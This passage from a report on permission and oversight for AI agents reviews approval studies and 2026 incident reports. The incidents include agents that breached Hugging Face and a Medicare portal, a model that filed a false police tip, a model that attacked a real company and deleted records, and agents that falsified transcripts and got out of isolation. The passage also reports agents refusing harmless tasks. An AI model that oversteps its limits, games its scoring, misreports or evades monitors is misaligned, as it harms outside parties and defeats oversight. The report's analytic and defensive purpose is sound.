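People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the person. It correctly referred all seven overreaching actions, but people in this group blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreach.

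A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 39.6 percent. Ten of the 35 people banned access to private information, yet the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35. It did so for 12 of the 34 people who approved every action.

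A user may reasonably decide to accept more help than they first requested, so some of these approvals were not mistakes. This argument is sound for a $12 travel insurance policy but weaker for private messages, because the people who wrote them had no say in the decision.

### Whether agents use only the data they need

Fewer requests would need review if agents limited themselves to necessary data. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a software development site. Each task came with invented chats, emails or notes that mixed useful facts with sensitive ones. In one case, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change using a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. It completed the task but mentioned the absence in its comment.

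The researchers then added an instruction that explained which information was sensitive and gave worked examples.

| Model | Tasks with a leak, before | Tasks with a leak, after | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
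| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instruction reduced leaks for every model, but agents completed somewhat fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests. Most of the reduction in leaks came from forum posts. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 post-writing tasks without the instruction, and in 18 with it. For comments on code changes, the number rose from 10 to 11 out of 20 tasks.

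A model's answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to how it handles sensitive information during tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly whether it should share the sensitive facts, it answered correctly about 92 percent of the time, but during the tasks it kept those facts private only about 64 percent of the time.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents in a workspace of six simulated apps, and 12 of them leaked information in more than half the scenarios. Several of the agents that were best at completing tasks were also among the worst for leaks. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these rates do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most leaks happen on steps where the agent does what it was supposed to do. A user who checks only whether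 the task is finished would not notice these leaks.

These benchmarks mainly measure what agents disclose, while intelligence rules also restrict what an agency collects. There is less evidence on collection, but the findings are similar. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents chose tools with more access than necessary more often after a temporary failure. In the supplier check, an agent might ask to buy a report on the director because the company register was offline for a minute. A harness should therefore retry the less intrusive source before accepting that it was not enough.

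It is also hard to say in advance which data a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the main unsolved problems in limiting agents' data use. For example, a user who asks an agent to find out whether a supplier is reliable hasn't specified whether the director's health is relevant.

### Rules on each tool call

A harness can also check each tool call against written rules, without relying on the agent's judgment. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. For the supplier check, one rule might allow mailbox searches only for the previous company's address and only for one year. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

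Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old rules, P, with the new ones, P′. A change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. Formally, this means A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Any other change needs approval.

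Narrowing the mailbox search from a year to a month would therefore go through automatically, but adding the address of the director's spouse would need approval. Only 6 percent of changes in the tests needed approval, so a system like this could greatly reduce the number of prompts.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. With a simulated user who approved every expansion of the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

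However, the researchers let the agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely in these tests. The results are good evidence that rules can prevent harmful actions, but little evidence about excessive reading. Stricter limits may also stop more legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another rule-based system on AgentDojo, and the system reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points even with simulated human approval for some blocked actions.

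*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also require correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write. If a rule allows searches of the whole mailbox, enforcing it perfectly will not protect the director.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule might let the agent email the purchasing manager, but it can't easily detect whether the email repeats something from a restricted file. The harness can detect this only by tracking where the information came from.

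CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by separating planning from data processing, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains. Before seeing any outside data, a model turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values depend on which others. Before each tool call, it checks whether the data may go where the call would send it. For example, a policy could let information from the mailbox reach the manager but not a commercial data seller.

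*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which isolates an agent from most of the computer. A sandbox that permits email permits emails with any content, while CaMeL can take into account where the content came from.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, so it needs a description in advance of what each tool's results will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that developers had to add this information to the tool descriptions before agents performed reasonably well. Developers only have to do this once, but open-ended research is harder to accommodate, because an agent often can't plan its next step until it reads the last result. In the supplier check, the agent didn't have the director's name until it opened the register.

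Shi and colleagues also note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well the agent completes tasks. A related system in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) handled realistic banking tasks, but some kinds of task required weaker protection. The system does require developers to state where they have weakened the protection.

Hossain and colleagues used data tracking to produce the facts in their prompts. Their monitor gives each new file the combined history of everything the agent used to make it. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of harmful actions that took effect fell from 43.3 percent to 5.0 percent for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

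This approach is deliberately cautious, so a summary of the mailbox remains restricted even if it contains nothing private. But tracking does little about aggregation, because a profile built entirely from unrestricted public pages inherits no restrictions. Restricting such a profile would require a separate rule for information that identifies or profiles a person.

### A second model as the approver

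A second model can check whether an action fits the user's request, which a fixed rule usually can't. Claude Code's automatic checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The checker blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while 13.6 percent of testers refused those same commands.

The checker did slightly worse on real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, missing 17 percent of 52 such actions, according to Anthropic. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The harness lets the agent read and search files without consulting the checker, so these figures are little evidence of whether it would stop an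 agent from reading too much.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested less obvious violations in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, and the permission checkers did much worse. The researchers gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files. Many requests didn't say whose files the agent could delete. The checkers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex.

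Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the earlier results contained the rule the agent was breaking. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers missed between 8 and 26 percent of these actions, compared with 67 to 92 percent on a repeat of the original test. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the researchers gave the sentence to the agents themselves, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

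The researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so ordinary users would probably write less complete ones. The result is still a good argument for the request form in the illustrative scheme, because a form that names one person and one question gives a checker a definite limit to enforce.

Adding another checker can do more harm than good. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), Jing, Chen and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests whose correct answers followed from formal access rules. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree eliminated the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests.

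Jing and colleagues also found that a system may refuse a request without judging it. In one setup, a small model failed to give a usable answer to about three-quarters of 160 requests, and the system blocked them all. An auditor who counted only blocked requests might mistake this for strict enforcement.

### Dividing the work

The three kinds of approver tend to make different mistakes.

| Approver | What it can judge | How it tends to err |
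|---|---|---|
| A person | Whether the purpose justifies the intrusion, including facts that nobody wrote down | Approves by habit, especially after many prompts or when the prompt omits the history |
| A second model | Whether an action fits the request, at the same speed for thousands of actions | Assumes consent that the user never gave, or refuses legitimate work |
| A fixed rule | Whether a call or data transfer falls within exact limits | Enforces a bad rule faithfully and blocks cases that its author did not foresee |

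It would be sensible for a person to approve a research plan at the start and for the harness to turn it into fixed rules. A second model could look for actions that follow the rules but don't suit the plan's purpose, and refer a few back to the person. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual approval prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, many may reject a plan because they want a better one, so this doesn't show that they would notice an intrusive plan.

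*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring a system's wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as the attacks it prevents. An operator of information-gathering agents would also need to measure how well the system protects the people its agents research. In the studies of human approval, the reviewers stood in for the user or decided what the user had allowed, and none represented a person being researched, such as the supplier's director.

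A reviewer from outside the user's team might refuse more often, but could still tire after hundreds of similar requests. An operator could measure this fatigue by planting improper requests and comparing how many the reviewer refuses at the start and end of a shift.

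## Incident reports: AI agents that exceeded their permission

The approval studies mostly used requests that researchers had planted or simulated. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported real cases in which their agents broke into systems or misused websites belonging to other organizations. The companies were running these agents themselves, in tests or for internal work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

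In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is told which weakness to use and must retrieve secret data as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness did not provide a way in.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack began on July 11 and wound down the next day.

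The agents had a way to produce the secret data without completing their tasks, but they expected the scoring system to check their records and reject an answer obtained that way. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, then joined it anyway.

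OpenAI noticed the attack only after it had been contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The company reported the attack publicly on July 21, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore.

### The Medicare portal

On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the Hugging Face attack with a public notice about the risks of AI agents. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not tell the government for another seven weeks.

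That agent's task was to research medical spending. On June 19 it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government released to parliament.

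OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

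Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long (AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

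### The false police tip

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

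On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page did not describe a suspect. The tip went to a spam folder and police did not investigate it, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), and they called the delay unacceptable.

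The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that a website restricted to paying or authorized users, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. It notified each government agency involved and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

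| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | Exploit test software, in isolation | Research medical spending | Invent and perform harmless tasks on random web pages |
| What the agents did | About 700 attacked an outside company | One broke in and retrieved non-public data | One submitted an invented witness account |
| Role of information gathering | The aim, to learn how the scoring worked | The aim, to find spending data | Neither aim nor by-product, since the agent supplied false information |
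| Who noticed | Others contained the attack before OpenAI noticed | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Anthropic, reviewing test logs |
| Time until the company noticed | About a week, according to unnamed sources | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| When the company told the affected organization | By July 21, when it reported the attack publicly | September 10, after 83 days | October 7, after 81 days |

### Finding a violation and reporting it

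The FISA Court's rules require the government to report a violation in writing immediately after discovering it. The report must explain what happened, how the government will correct the violation, and what it will do with any information it obtained.

This duty shortens only the second part of the delay, from discovery to report. The court received notice of the NSA's alert list violations within days of their discovery, but they had gone on for almost three years. OpenAI found the Medicare breach much sooner, then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Anthropic reported the police tip nine days after finding it.

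A company needs some time to confirm that an agent reached a real system, but it can send a short warning before it finishes investigating. The Medicare portal's weakness was still there when Services Australia checked, 88 days after the breach, so another intruder could have used it in the meantime.

The AI companies told the organizations affected, whereas people whose messages the FBI searches improperly rarely find out. But the FISA Court can restrict a surveillance program after a violation, as it did with the telephone archive, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a court's approval each year to keep running their agents.

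### What a tiered scheme would have changed

The Medicare agent's task involved no named person, so the illustrative scheme would have let it read general public pages without approval. The scheme forbids breaking into a server, but a written rule would not have stopped the agent. A list of approved websites would not have helped much either, because the agent worked through the portal's public interface.

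The scheme's best chance to prevent the breach was the agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare. If the harness had recognized that attempt and paused the agent, the agent would never have reached the Medicare portal. Without a pause, the scheme would probably only have recorded the breach, since it happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia and an alert would have been too slow.

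Permission tiers would have made little difference in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents, but they exchanged messages through a shared service that they were allowed to use for another purpose. A check of tool names would not have flagged this. A permission check also stops controlling agents once they escape the environment that contains it.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so operators should keep logs where agents can't change them. A separate monitor on outgoing traffic could also have helped by counting how many agents were contacting the same company, because hundreds of unusual connections in a day should be easier to notice than one.

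The police tip exposes a gap in the illustrative scheme, which mainly grades how an agent obtains information. Its ban on deception would cover an invented witness, but software might not recognize the deception. A simpler rule, requiring approval before an agent submits any form, would have held the tip for review. The reviewer would probably have refused, since an AI model hadn't seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. Anthropic could also have avoided the problem by testing on copies of websites.

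The scheme fits the restricted data better. An agent that reached a paywall would have to name the fact it needed and ask a reviewer to approve a purchase. That would slow the agent down, but only if the harness made it stop and ask at paywalls.

### Missing rules and unenforced rules

The instructions for the police test lacked a rule about forms. Claude's web-fetching tool had limits, but it did not enforce them completely. A better-written rule would help only in the first case.

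Four earlier incidents at Anthropic involved both problems. In each, Claude was trying to retrieve secret data from a practice target in a cybersecurity test. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

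Anthropic first described the incidents as operational errors and said that clearer instructions might have prevented them all, according to The Decoder. It later found this account too generous to the models. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. But Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public site, mostly continued even after Anthropic made it clearer that the site was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

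Stating a limit is therefore worthwhile but can't replace enforcing it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor Anthropic has since added that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents, though it already knew what they needed to catch.

Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automatic checker. Even that checker would have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic tested.

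### What companies must disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic published much of this information voluntarily. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own tests, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

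METR's investigation shows how much such work depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own internal investigation, and could remove non-public information from the report. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts.

METR says the report mentions anything important to its conclusions that the redactions removed. But it acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers. Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation with broader access, which will last at least eight weeks and in which employees may share confidential information.

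Legal reporting duties do not cover every incident listed here. A California law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover a false police tip or a breach of aggregate health statistics. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it also focuses on severe harm. Data breach laws usually require the organization that held the personal information to notify people, but the Medicare agent apparently did not reach any personal information.

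*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Neither account specifies a deadline or a penalty comparable to the FISA Court's power to restrict surveillance. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

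### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Companies decide which incidents to publish, so a company with few published cases may have safer agents or be looking less carefully. Reported rates can also vary widely within one company. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in about 47,000. Its later review found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million.

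The first review covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the second included many transcripts in which it could not have. The first also missed a set of transcripts containing an incident from January, which Anthropic didn't find until August. The second found no other cases at least as severe, but that finding doesn't cover lesser violations. Anthropic found the police tip almost three weeks after publishing the results.

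Agents in cybersecurity tests are told to attack something and often lack the safeguards of released products, so their failure rate probably overstates the risk in ordinary use. This reasoning applies less to the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, where the agents had everyday tasks. To estimate how often such tasks go wrong, an outsider would need to know in how many of them the agent had live internet access, and how thoroughly the company searched the logs for violations.
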